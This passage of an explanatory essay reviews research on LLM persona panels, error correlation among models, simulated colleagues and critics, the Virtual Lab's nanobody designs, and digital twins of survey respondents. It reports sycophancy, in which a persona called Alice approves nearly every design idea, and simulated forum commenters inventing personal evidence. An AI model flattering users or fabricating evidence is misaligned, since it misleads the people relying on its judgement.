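Readers can see the first two in a single exchange. The third takes a set of questions with known answers to measure, and it is the only one that makes a combined judgement more accurate. An identity from the theory of combined predictions, which Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, trace to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), helps to show why:

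squared error of the mean = average squared error − variance of the estimates.

In symbols, if t is the truth, xᵢ are the estimates and m is their mean,

(m − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − m)².

Let the true figure be 50%. The table works the identity for three invented panels.

| Estimates | Mean | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
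| 60, 62, 64 | 62 | 146.7 | 2.7 | 144 |
| 38, 62, 68 | 56 | 204 | 168 | 36 |
| 52, 62, 72 | 62 | 210.7 | 66.7 | 144 |

The members of the second panel are individually less accurate than those of the first, with an average squared error of 204 against 146.7. But one member's estimate is too low and the others' are too high, so much of the error cancels. The third panel's estimates vary far more than the first panel's, but they have the same wrong average, so the extra variety doesn't make the panel more accurate.

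The identity does not prove that making a group more diverse will make it more accurate, as the third panel shows, though people often cite it as proof. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) warns that the identity is only algebra, and that changing the spread of the estimates usually changes their average error too. It also points to forecasting data in which groups with more spread had larger collective errors.

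A second formula turns overlap between errors into a head count. Suppose that k members make errors of equal variance σ², and that the errors of any two members have correlation r. The variance of the group's average error is then σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. For n fully independent members it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

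With five personas and a correlation of r = 0.8, the effective number of independent views, n, is 5/4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more personas barely helps, since n can never exceed 1/r, which here is 1.25. Even this can overstate the panel's usefulness, because r does not reflect constant errors. If every persona overestimates every figure by 12 points, averaging their answers leaves the full 12-point error in place.

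### How much the errors overlap

Even different models do not make fully independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company overlapped more. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

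In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent votes. Human annotators scored 4.0 to 5.8 on the same measure. The panel's majority vote was 0.2 points better than the best single model on one dataset, and 6.5 and 2.5 points worse on two others. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

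Some of those errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences over which people disagree. Correlated errors also occur in forecasting, where answers can be checked against events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Part of this correlation arises because surprising events push all forecasters' errors in the same direction, but earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3.

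Views from one model under different prompts are generally even less independent than views from different models. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges to check product labels. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Yuelyu Ji (2026) had GPT-5.5 Chat play a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, who had to decide whether a given text supported a claim. The personas' errors were strongly correlated, especially those of the advocate and the domain expert.

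Better-written personas did not solve the problem. Ji used software to rewrite the prompts based on the panel's failures. One new version of the sceptic raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points, but the panel still got 49 of 120 test items wrong under every version tried. Discussion added little, since second-round arguments mostly stayed close to those already made in the first. It is unclear whether the panel was more accurate than a single model. On one dataset it scored 8.5 points higher than GPT-5 mini but 1.3 points lower than a reasoning model, and Ji did not test GPT-5.5 Chat alone.

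*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* reports a more encouraging result. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) wrote 31 personas and asked each which of two stories was more like a third. Eighteen were analysts, such as a postcolonial critic or a computational narratologist, and thirteen were laypeople, such as a taxi driver or a football player. The analysts were slightly less accurate individually than the laypeople (71.0% against 71.7%), but their errors were less correlated (0.39 against 0.46) and their majority vote was slightly more accurate (76.0% against 75.3%).

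So personas with distinct methods can make errors that overlap slightly less. However, the difference between the two votes is only one or two of the 200 test items, and the study did not compare them with repeated answers from the same models without personas. The feminist literary critic scored lowest, but Upravitelev and colleagues suggest that some of its supposed mistakes may be valid readings that the answer key leaves out.

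### Persona panels at equal cost

A panel of three personas debating for three rounds produces nine answers. Testing whether the personas improve the results requires comparing those answers with nine from the same model without personas. Early work on debate mostly omitted this comparison. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) cites Choi and colleagues' 2025 finding that majority voting alone accounts for most of debate's reported gains, and its own experiments support this.

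Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran the most complete comparison, on 23 openly downloadable models. For each model, they chose the three personas that were furthest apart in its internal representations, from a list of 50 eccentric personas that included a Zen master who speaks in riddles. The table shows average accuracy in percent for four ways of using a model. The last three columns use nine answers each.

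| Task | One answer | Debate with personas | Debate without personas | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.0 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School word problems | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic questions | 69.9 | 75.2 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 73.9 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

A persona panel usually beats a single answer, as the first two columns show, but the other two columns show that the same models did better without the personas. The first two columns alone therefore make the panel look more useful than it is. A debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens as a plain vote, because every participant rereads the others' answers.

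Ferreira and colleagues first suspected that such odd characters could not follow one another's arguments. To check, they built teams ranging from three nearly identical personas to the three most different ones. The nearly identical teams did worst, scoring 4 to 7 points below debate without personas, and the diverse teams lost less. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that playing any assigned character makes a small model somewhat less accurate, an effect they call a "persona tax", and that diversity slightly reduces the damage. More diverse personas did not make the first answers disagree more often, so the differences written into the prompts apparently did not affect the votes.

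These results may not hold for the strongest current models. The largest of the 23 models tested had 109 billion parameters, and the tax shrank as models became more capable. On that largest model, persona teams beat the plain vote on academic questions by 87% to 83%, though Ferreira and colleagues rightly call a single model an anecdote. The personas were also thinking styles, such as a Zen master, rather than professions matched to the task, such as a cardiologist or a pharmacist. Matched professions might do better, but matched experts had only a tiny effect on single answers, so there is little reason to expect a large difference.

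Giving the participants different jobs has had similar results. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a "Tribunal" in which two roles put forward quotations for and against a claim and an auditor checks them. A single small model judged 186 of 300 claims correctly. This rose to 195 when the Tribunal's verdict, if it reached one, replaced the model's. Asking the small model five times and taking the majority answer, at about the same cost, gave 196.

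In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, teams of different weak and middling models sometimes beat their best member by more than 10 points on knowledge questions, and voting usually achieved this with less computation than debate. However, accuracy mostly tracked how good the members were rather than how much they differed. Pavlíček and colleagues found no gain in reliability from using an auditor from another model family.

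Aitchison and colleagues report that the best way to divide five forecasts among models never gave all five to one model, but their rules guaranteed this by allowing at most three forecasts per model. Their test of mixing models in varying proportions provides better evidence. It used a scale on which always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, whereas adding a model specially trained to forecast gained about 2.7. The true gains are probably smaller, because Aitchison and colleagues chose the best proportions on the same 113 questions they used for scoring. The pattern still makes sense, because a second model helps when its errors differ from the first model's, and models from different companies may make similar errors.

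The participants can also get different information. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) notes that agents reading the same documents tend to make the same errors, and shows mathematically that dividing the documents among them makes their errors less correlated. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reports that giving each agent unique evidence also makes the agents less likely to follow one another. The committee could give the simulated family doctor only the discharge letter, and the simulated pharmacist a real list of drug interactions. Each would then know something the others do not, which different job titles alone would not achieve.

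### Sameness in open-ended answers

Votes and averages only make sense when a question has one right answer. The committee originally asked for comments on a draft, and such a request has many good responses. A panel that merely raised more of them would be useful even if its members shared factual blind spots.

By default, language models give surprisingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent each of 100 such requests to 25 models, 50 times per model. They measured similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with related meanings close together. Identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page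 about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's models gave the same one word for word.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic, vocabulary and format, so their typical similarity is about 0.7 even when they express clearly different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains after this correction. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample, 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time included a river, but people have long used that metaphor too, and neither study includes a comparison with people.

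The same study tested whether a persona helps by having fifteen models write metaphors on twelve topics, once with a plain request and once as "a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery". The poet's answers were much more varied by the embedding measures, with one estimate of the number of independent directions in which they spread rising from 44 to 120. But when another model sorted the answers by their central idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be due to chance. The persona mostly varied the wording. It also made the most common idea less dominant, but the count of ideas is uncertain because many of the poet's metaphors were too unusual to classify.

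Schaeffer and colleagues also tried an instruction with no persona, which was to think of the metaphor most models would write and then choose a different approach. It produced almost exactly as many ideas as the poet persona, so on this task the panel could use the instruction instead without losing ideas.

### Raising more considerations

The best case for persona panels comes from research on idea generation. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ideas from human participants and 99 simulated ones. With no persona, the simulated group produced 89 distinct combinations of idea categories. With 99 randomly chosen ordinary personas, it produced 208. Its ideas then covered 27 categories, compared with 28 for the human group. Personas of creative fitness entrepreneurs also helped, but less, probably because they resemble one another and so give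 the model less varied starting points.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) gave GPT-4o personas ranging from business students to Martians, and the variety of its product ideas did not rise steadily with the strangeness of the persona. The more eccentric personas produced ideas less like those of humans, but not necessarily a wider range of them. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) adds that the set of personas that best represents a population may not produce the widest range of ideas. For example, a committee that wants to anticipate complaints might include several patients with unusual difficulties, even though most patients have none.

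Coverage is easier to achieve than accuracy because only one member of the panel has to find the right answer. If only the simulated nurse notices that the leaflet gives a ward number nobody answers at night, the committee can check the number and fix it, even though the other four members missed it. In a vote, the same remark would lose four to one. Upravitelev and colleagues used 31 personas, and on one of their models at least one persona chose the right story on 99% of items, but the majority did so on only 74%. With two options and 31 attempts, the 99% is not impressive in itself, and it is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer on seeing it. Members of a hospital committee often can when the answer is a practical concern about their own ward, but mostly can't when it is a percentage.

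Separate conversations help with estimates because they keep one persona's mistake from spreading to the rest, but they can make ideas less varied. When GPT-4o produced one product idea per fresh conversation, variety dropped sharply, presumably because each conversation began with the same obvious idea. A committee collecting concerns can give each conversation a different persona, or keep to one conversation and ask for concerns not yet on the list.

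## Working with simulated colleagues

A committee that collects concerns from a simulated nurse and a simulated patient is treating them roughly as colleagues. Its members may enjoy the work more, feel pushed to think harder, and come away with more or better ideas. But the hospital ultimately needs a guideline that works in practice, so that fewer patients come back with a second heart attack. Most studies of simulated colleagues have relied on questionnaires, which can measure enjoyment in a few minutes. Judging ideas fairly requires someone who doesn't know where they came from, and testing a guideline requires patients and takes months.

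### A sense of company

Quan, Albassam and colleagues (2026) built a brainstorming program called MultiColleagues, described in *Towards AI as Colleagues*. The user picks a team from nine personas, such as a user researcher, a system architect and a market analyst, all running on GPT-4o. Each persona drafts an opening thought, and the program chooses which one speaks first. The program pauses after every message so the user can type something, let the personas carry on, or call a facilitator, which sums up the discussion and asks whether to keep exploring ideas or start narrowing them down. A switch sets the whole team to either exploring or narrowing down.

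Twenty people, mostly students in computing and related fields, each worked on a problem they had brought, spending about ten minutes with MultiColleagues and about ten with ordinary ChatGPT. Both systems used GPT-4o, and the order varied between participants. The table gives the average results.

| Measure | MultiColleagues | ChatGPT | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt like working with a teammate (1–7) | 5.75 | 5.05 | 0.046 |
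| Engagement and flow (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.45 | 0.014 |
| User's own rating of quality and novelty (1–7) | 5.95 | 4.97 | below 0.01 |
| Words the user typed | 105 | 51 | below 0.001 |
| Length of session in minutes | 12.9 | 9.8 | 0.006 |
| Originality as scored by GPT-5 (1–5) | 3.78 | 3.59 | 0.202 |

Participants clearly contributed more in the sessions with MultiColleagues, typing about twice as many words, and the difference remained when measured per minute. One said they had forgotten the colleagues were AI, and another felt like a project manager chatting with a team. The evidence that participants felt they were working with teammates is weaker, since a p-value of 0.046 can easily turn up by chance among the ten ratings the researchers compared.

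It is also unclear how much the personas contributed to these results. MultiColleagues differed from ChatGPT in its short messages, pauses, facilitator and switch, and participants often mentioned these when explaining what they liked. One said that getting only a point or two at first made them want to join in, and another said that ChatGPT's long opening answers felt like a presentation. Quan and colleagues deliberately compared their program with the tool people already use, rather than with versions that each lacked one feature. An ordinary assistant told to make one point and then wait might have produced much of the same engagement.

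Some participants preferred ChatGPT for part of the work. They found its answers more complete and easier to act on, while the personas tended to stay inside their professions. One participant with a narrow machine learning problem got little from adding more occupations and would have preferred several machine learning specialists who differed in seniority and focus. Several participants said they would start with the personas and then take the best idea to ChatGPT to work out the details.

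### Whether the ideas improve

Participants thought their ideas were better and more novel with MultiColleagues, but GPT-5's originality scores showed no significant difference. Twenty people are too few to rule out a modest gain, and nobody had checked GPT-5's scores against human judges. Still, both results could be right, because someone who has typed twice as much has probably put more of their own thinking into the idea and may like it better for that reason.

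Quan and colleagues also measured how widely the participants' own contributions ranged. With MultiColleagues, each main topic branched into 6.45 sub-topics on average, compared with 3.50 with ChatGPT. This is better evidence than participants' ratings of their own ideas, but a program that keeps stopping to wait for user input will collect more of it.

An earlier system, PersonaFlow, gave its simulated experts something to read. Liu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PersonaFlow*, designed it for researchers moving into unfamiliar fields. It works in these steps:

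1. The user writes a research question.
2. GPT-4o proposes three experts to consult, whose profiles the user can edit.
3. The program searches a database of publications for papers that fit the chosen expert and the question.
4. The expert criticises the question in light of those papers.
5. The program offers revised questions, and the user can start again from any of them.

The papers matter because they bring in information the model may not have had. One participant, who studied cancer data, tried a simulated expert called "Spatial Gene Profiler", whose specialty was slightly outside their field, and found some of its papers relevant to their own research. Another found nothing of interest in the first batch, but seeing it led them to decide that their question was too vague and to rewrite it to mention language models.

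In the main test, 21 researchers used one simulated expert and then several. Their average rating of the criticism's helpfulness rose from 3.78 to 4.56 out of 5. But everyone did the two stages in the same order, so by the second stage they had more practice, more papers and a better question. The higher rating may therefore come from the extra experts, the extra round of work or the papers. Liu and colleagues did not compare the experts with an ordinary chatbot, partly because the sessions were already long. Nobody outside the study judged whether the final research questions were good.

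Thirteen of the participants edited simulated experts to reflect their own background. They found these experts easier to understand and to picture as real people, but such edits work against the reason for consulting an expert from another field. A cardiologist on the hospital committee, for example, could gradually turn the simulated family doctor into a second cardiologist.

### Wanting to hear "that's a bad idea"

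For *Will This Tool Ever Push Back or Challenge Me?* (2026), Adavi, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 18 employees of a large technology company in the summer of 2024 about how they get other people's views on their work. Many said they valued colleagues who challenged them. Each employee then brought a current problem to a group of GPT-4 agents: a designer, an engineer, a machine learning researcher and a "Sage" that summed up.

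The employees liked getting several perspectives at once, although nearly all of them spent more than half the conversation with a single agent. They trusted suggestions that matched what they already had in mind. One software developer thought well of an idea for guided walkthroughs partly because a teammate had suggested something similar. When a suggestion was new to them, they wanted a source or an explanation before taking it seriously. They also complained that the agents didn't challenge them, and one wondered whether the tool would ever call something a bad idea.

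Adavi and colleagues had told the agents to build on one another's answers in the spirit of "yes, and", a rule from improvised theatre. The lack of resistance is therefore partly a result of the design and is weak evidence of what a persona could do under other instructions. People wanted to be challenged, but an unsupported challenge from a machine did not persuade them. A human colleague who objects has a track record and knows the organisation. One data scientist said she could guess what her colleagues wanted and valued, but had no idea what kind of person would hold the view a model gave.

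Colleagues do more than provide information. A compliance manager consulted engineers and lawyers about a contract partly so that they would follow it later. The hospital committee has the same reason to consult real family doctors, since a simulated one will never have to carry out the guideline. Several employees worried that such tools would make them talk to one another less. They most liked using the tools to rehearse. For example, a developer facing a strict security review wanted to try her plan on a simulated reviewer to prepare for the questions.

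### Alice, who liked everything

*She was useful, but a bit too optimistic* (Deep, Bharadhidasan and Kocaballi, 2025) studied a persona that represented a customer. The persona, Alice, was a fictional owner of a sustainable restaurant. GPT-4 wrote her biography, and her speech included "umm". Eight professional app and website designers interviewed Alice about the business, brainstormed app features, and then asked for comments on sketches of the app's screens.

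The designers' median rating for usefulness was 6 out of 7. They could question Alice immediately, without recruiting anyone, and the answers seemed most varied when there was a concrete sketch to discuss. The four junior designers found it easier to believe in Alice as a real person than the four senior ones did (median 6 against 4), although with groups this small, the difference is only suggestive. Alice also missed features in the sketches and described some that weren't there.

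Four of the eight designers complained that Alice approved of everything. When one designer asked whether a two-hour session on organic farming would bring in customers, Alice said it could be really effective and mentioned neither staff nor cost. When another proposed rewards for returning packaging, Alice began, "Ahh, I love that idea!" A real restaurant owner might have liked both ideas, but would probably have asked who would pay for them. The senior designers in particular missed hearing real users' irritation, which often shows where a design has gone wrong.

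Deep and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with and flatter the user. One likely cause is reinforcement learning in which human raters favour encouraging answers, and a persona prompt does not undo that training. The setup may have added to the problem through Alice's instructions to give short, natural replies without unnecessary disclaimers, which left little room for caveats, and through leading questions such as "do you think this will help you gain more customers?"

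This is the most serious weakness of a simulated critic, because approval from a critic that approves of everything carries almost no information. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that half of a designer's ideas are sound and half are flawed. The probability that an idea is sound, given that the critic approves of it, is then

P(sound | approves) = a / (a + b),

where a is the share of sound ideas that the critic approves and b is the share of flawed ones. If Alice approves 95% of the sound ideas and 90% of the flawed ones, approval raises the probability from 50% to only 51%. A critic that approves 80% of the sound ideas and 30% of the flawed ones would raise it to 73%.

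The same formula shows why ordering a persona to disagree only partly solves the problem. A devil's advocate that objects to every idea is no better than Alice at separating good ideas from bad. Its individual objections can still be useful if the user can check them, as when it asks how many staff the farming session would need. But the user has to decide which ideas are good, and an inexperienced designer may drop a good one because the objection sounds expert.

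### Making a simulated critic less agreeable

Deep and colleagues recommend asking the persona for risks, costs and a devil's advocate's view, but they did not test whether this would have changed Alice's answers. They also cite research in which worked examples in the prompt or extra training on synthetic data partly reduced sycophancy.

Some evidence suggests that people benefit from hearing opposition. Adavi and colleagues mention an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which people who looked up controversial issues and saw several agents debate them became less inclined to favour information that fitted their existing views. They also point to promising work by Chiang and colleagues on an AI devil's advocate in group decisions, but they doubt that the role should be fixed, because a good colleague may begin as a sceptic and end up supporting the idea. The wording of a critical role can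 also matter, as it did for the sceptic in Ji's fact-checking panel, though that task had an answer key, unlike most drafts and business plans.

PersonaFlow requires a criticism step, which at least prevents an expert from only offering praise. It also attaches papers, which is close to what the employees in Adavi's study asked for. A committee could similarly require each objection to name the sentence in the draft that causes the problem and the patient it would harm. No study has yet given simulated critics a mixture of sound and deliberately flawed plans and counted how often they could tell the two apart. Such a test would need few resources and would show directly whether any of these remedies works.

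### Simulating the readers of a draft

In *Virtual Comments* (2024), the writer Gwern proposes that authors on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, get criticism of their drafts by simulating particular people who are known to be critical. Gwern considers a plain request to "criticize this essay" hardly worthwhile, because the replies tend to be flattering or obvious. But most language models have learned about the forum's regular writers from its text during training. An author could therefore ask a model for the comments that Eliezer Yudkowsky or Gwern would leave on a draft, fix any real problems they reveal, and publish.

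In the fuller version, developers would fine-tune a model on all the forum's posts and comments, or put a large part of them into its input. The model would write comments in the names of particular people and predict the score readers would give each one, and the program would discard those with low predicted scores. The author would see the rest, sorted into categories such as confusing passages, related work and criticism. The simulated comments would disappear on publication, so nobody could mistake them for real ones.

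Gwern also found a flaw in the plan. Highly rated comments on the forum often contain strong evidence, such as personal experience, so a model generating a high-scoring comment may invent some. The simulated Gwern might write, "I've tried x over 100× and it never worked!", which would be a serious objection if it were true. This failure is the opposite of Alice's and may be harder to notice, because the author wanted tough, specific comments. Gwern saw it in outputs from a base model, and thinks finished chatbots invent less but are worse in other ways, such as being reluctant to judge.

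Simulated comments have an advantage over Alice because they can be checked against the comments of real readers. An author can save the predicted objections, publish the draft, and see whether anyone raises them. Gwern reports no such test. Fixing a problem before publication would remove the predicted objection, so the test needs an unrevised draft or an older post that the model has never seen. A vague objection such as "this needs more evidence" will match somebody's comment on almost any post, so the simulated readers' objections should be compared with those produced by a plain request for criticism, by a judge who doesn't know which came from which. If the real Yudkowsky doesn't raise an objection predicted for him, that is little evidence that the prediction was wrong, since he rarely comments any more.

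### From a conversation to a laboratory

The Virtual Lab went further than any of these projects in testing its results externally. Kyle Swanson, James Zou, John Pak and colleagues published it in *Nature* in July 2025. According to Stanford's *Researchers create 'virtual scientists' to solve complex biological problems* (2025), a human researcher gives a problem to an agent acting as principal investigator, the head of a laboratory. That agent decides which specialists to create. For a project on the virus that causes COVID-19, it chose an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine learning expert. Every project also has a critic to look for errors. The agents meet as a group and one-to-one with the investigator, and the human researchers read the transcripts.

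The agents decided to work on nanobodies, small antibody fragments that can stick to a virus, because they argued that smaller molecules would be easier to model reliably. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure the agents then put together, which started from four known nanobodies and proposed mutations. One program estimated how plausible each mutated protein was, another predicted how it would fit against the virus, and a third estimated how tightly it would bind. The agents' procedure used a weighted combination of the scores to select 92 designs.

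Pak's laboratory then made the designs. More than 90% were soluble proteins when produced in bacteria, so the mutations had mostly not ruined the molecule. Two showed promising new binding. One gained binding to two recent variants of the virus, JN.1 and KP.3, and still bound the original strain strongly. The other bound JN.1, which its parent did not.

Whether a protein binds can be tested directly, so these results do not depend on how expert the agents seemed. They are still early results, though Stanford presents the work as a step towards a better vaccine. A protein that binds to a virus may not stop an infection, and Kim, Kwon and colleagues list potency, safety and behaviour in the body among the things still to test. It is also hard to judge whether two successes in 92 is a good rate without knowing how many a human team would have had with the same four nanobodies and software.

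The laboratory test provides even less evidence about the effect of the roles. Much of the biological knowledge came from the three specialised programs, which would give the same scores whoever ran them. People also chose the problem, supplied tools that the agents asked for and kept the plans affordable. Zou estimates that the researchers intervened about 1% of the time, but a short intervention can have a large effect. Kim, Kwon and colleagues note that the quality of the work depended heavily on the wording of the meeting agendas.

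The same commentary makes only one comparison, in which teams with specialists and a critic produced coherent strategies, and the critics caught mistakes in code and reasoning, whereas teams of generic agents argued in circles and often failed to settle on a plan. This is plausible evidence for roles, because a long project needs somebody to divide the work and somebody to check it. But the commentary gives no figures, and it compares the agents' discussions, not the proteins. It also uses a weak baseline, since a single agent with the same tools and computing budget, told to plan the work and check its own code, would be a stronger one than a group of identical agents told to hold a meeting.

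The decisive experiment would send designs from both to the laboratory without saying which were which. This would be expensive because, if about 2% of designs succeed, the laboratory would need to test roughly a thousand from each side to reliably detect even a doubling of that rate.

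## What it means to match a real person's judgement

To test a simulated patient, one can put the same question to real patients and compare the answers. This is the nearest equivalent to a laboratory test of whether a designed protein binds to a virus. A simulation can agree with real people in one respect and differ greatly in another, so the result depends on what one compares.

Suppose the hospital committee wants to know how willing its patients would be to call an ambulance if their chest pain returned, on a scale from 1 to 7. A simulation of those patients could be right about

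- the group average, say 4.8
- the spread of answers, including how many patients sit at 1 or 2
- the ordering of individuals, which would tell a nurse whom to phone first
- one individual's answer, such as a 2 from a particular patient
- the response to a change, for instance how far a reworded leaflet would raise the average.

The same levels apply when the simulation stands for working professionals or for a whole country.

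### Measuring agreement

Four measures come up again and again in this research.

- Accuracy is 1 − (mean absolute deviation ÷ range). The mean absolute deviation is the average distance between the simulated and the real answer, and the range is the largest distance the scale allows. A simulation that answers 6 on a 1-to-7 scale when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. If the options have no natural order, researchers count exact matches instead.
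- Correlation, r, shows whether the simulated answers rise and fall with the real ones. It is 1 if they do so perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.
- The variance ratio is the variance of the simulated answers divided by the variance of the real ones. Many papers report its square root, the ratio of standard deviations. Simulated answers with a ratio below 1 are under-dispersed.
- Normalised accuracy is accuracy divided by people's own test-retest consistency, meaning how well their answers agree when they take the same survey again, usually two weeks later.

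In an invented example, three people answer three questions on a 1-to-7 scale. Ana answers (1, 4, 6), Ben (2, 5, 5) and Cora (3, 3, 7). A program that ignores who they are answers (2, 4, 6) for everyone, which matches the average for every question. It is off by an average of two-thirds of a point out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 0.89. Its answers correlate with Ana's at 0.99 and with Ben's and Cora's at 0.87 each. But they don't capture how the three people differ. Because the program gives everyone the same answer to a given question, we can't calculate a correlation across people.

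The high correlations come from differences between the questions. Everyone scores lower on the first question than on the third, and a program with information about which statements are popular will reproduce this pattern for anyone.

Other programs could fail differently. On the first question, the real answers are 1, 2 and 3.

| Simulated answers | Average | Variance ratio | Correlation across people | Accuracy |
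|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | right | 0 | undefined | 0.89 |
| 3, 2, 1 | right | 1 | −1 | 0.78 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 3 too high | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The program that orders people perfectly is the least accurate, while the most accurate one cannot tell them apart. A simulation that got every individual exactly right would also get the average, spread and ordering right, but none comes close. Even perfect answers about the current leaflet would not show how patients would respond to a new one.

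Some under-dispersion is expected even when guesses are good. If the committee knows only a patient's age, its best guess is the average answer for that age, and these averages vary less than individual patients' answers. In the ideal case, where each guess is the true average for everyone who shares the known facts, the variance ratio equals r², so guesses that correlate with the real answers at 0.5 have a quarter of their variance. The program could restore the full spread by drawing a random answer from the patients of that age, but this would double the expected squared error and lower the correlation from 0.5 to 0.25. Unless the known facts settle the answer, the simulation that best guesses one patient's answer will therefore understate how much answers vary across patients.

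### A thousand interviews

A digital twin attempts the hardest of these levels, matching one real individual's answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life story, work and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes to subjects such as politics, religion and family. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

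The first version of the study used GPT-4o and became known for a normalised accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. The researchers have since rerun it with Claude Opus 5.5 and corrected several errors. The table shows how often each kind of simulation picked the person's exact answer.

| Basis for the answers | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
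| The person's short self-description | 59.7% |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing by 79.5% gives the best simulation a normalised accuracy of about 92%, but always choosing the most common answer scores 75% on the same scale without any information about the person. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency a simulation closes. The demographic twins close about 5% of it, the interview twins half, and the combined twins a substantial two-thirds.

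A simulation can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them, so a person's own consistency is not an upper limit on the simulation's accuracy. Someone who says yes to a question 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give the same answer twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A simulation that always says yes would match that person 80% of the time.

### The Columbia mega-study

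Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They started from a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans had answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. They gave each person's answers to GPT-4.1 and invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. They registered the studies and outcomes in advance, so they could not pick only the favourable ones afterwards.

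| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 means little without comparisons. The model achieved almost nine-tenths of its improvement over random answers without any information about the person. Its accuracy with the full data was not significantly higher than with 14 demographic facts (p = 0.37). If real answers were spread evenly along a scale, always choosing the midpoint would score 0.75.

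The full data did help order people, though a correlation of 0.20 is weak. Peng and colleagues give an example of how the ordering can improve without a gain in accuracy. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Their demographic twins both answer 3, while their full twins answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one point, but only the full twins' answers show which person feels less in control.

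The twins' mean answer also differed significantly from the human mean on 105 of the 164 outcomes, and the typical gap was about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues compare that gap to the error from a sample of only about ten people.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different measures. The correlations that Park and colleagues originally emphasised compare answers across questions for each person, as in the example of Ana, Ben and Cora, whereas the Columbia figure compares answers across people on each question. The interview study includes both kinds for GPT-4o. On the economic games, the within-person correlation averaged 0.42 in a subset of 100 participants, but the correlation across people was 0.09. Similarly, in the personality results with Claude Opus 5.5, demographic twins reached a within-person correlation of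 0.73, but their average error was no smaller than that from giving everyone the sample's mean score.

The two studies' accuracy figures are not comparable either. Random answers score 63% in one study but only 35% in the other, which counts exact matches and gives no credit for near misses.

A real difference probably remains after these adjustments, because the two studies asked about different things. The interviews and the General Social Survey both covered family, work and politics. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated the interview, but they estimate that the transcripts still contained the answers to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. The survey-based twins were given the person's answers to neighbouring questions. For example, a twin asked about sex before marriage already had the person's view on sex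 between young teenagers. In a smaller test with GPT-4o, hiding the whole block of related questions lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 60.2%.

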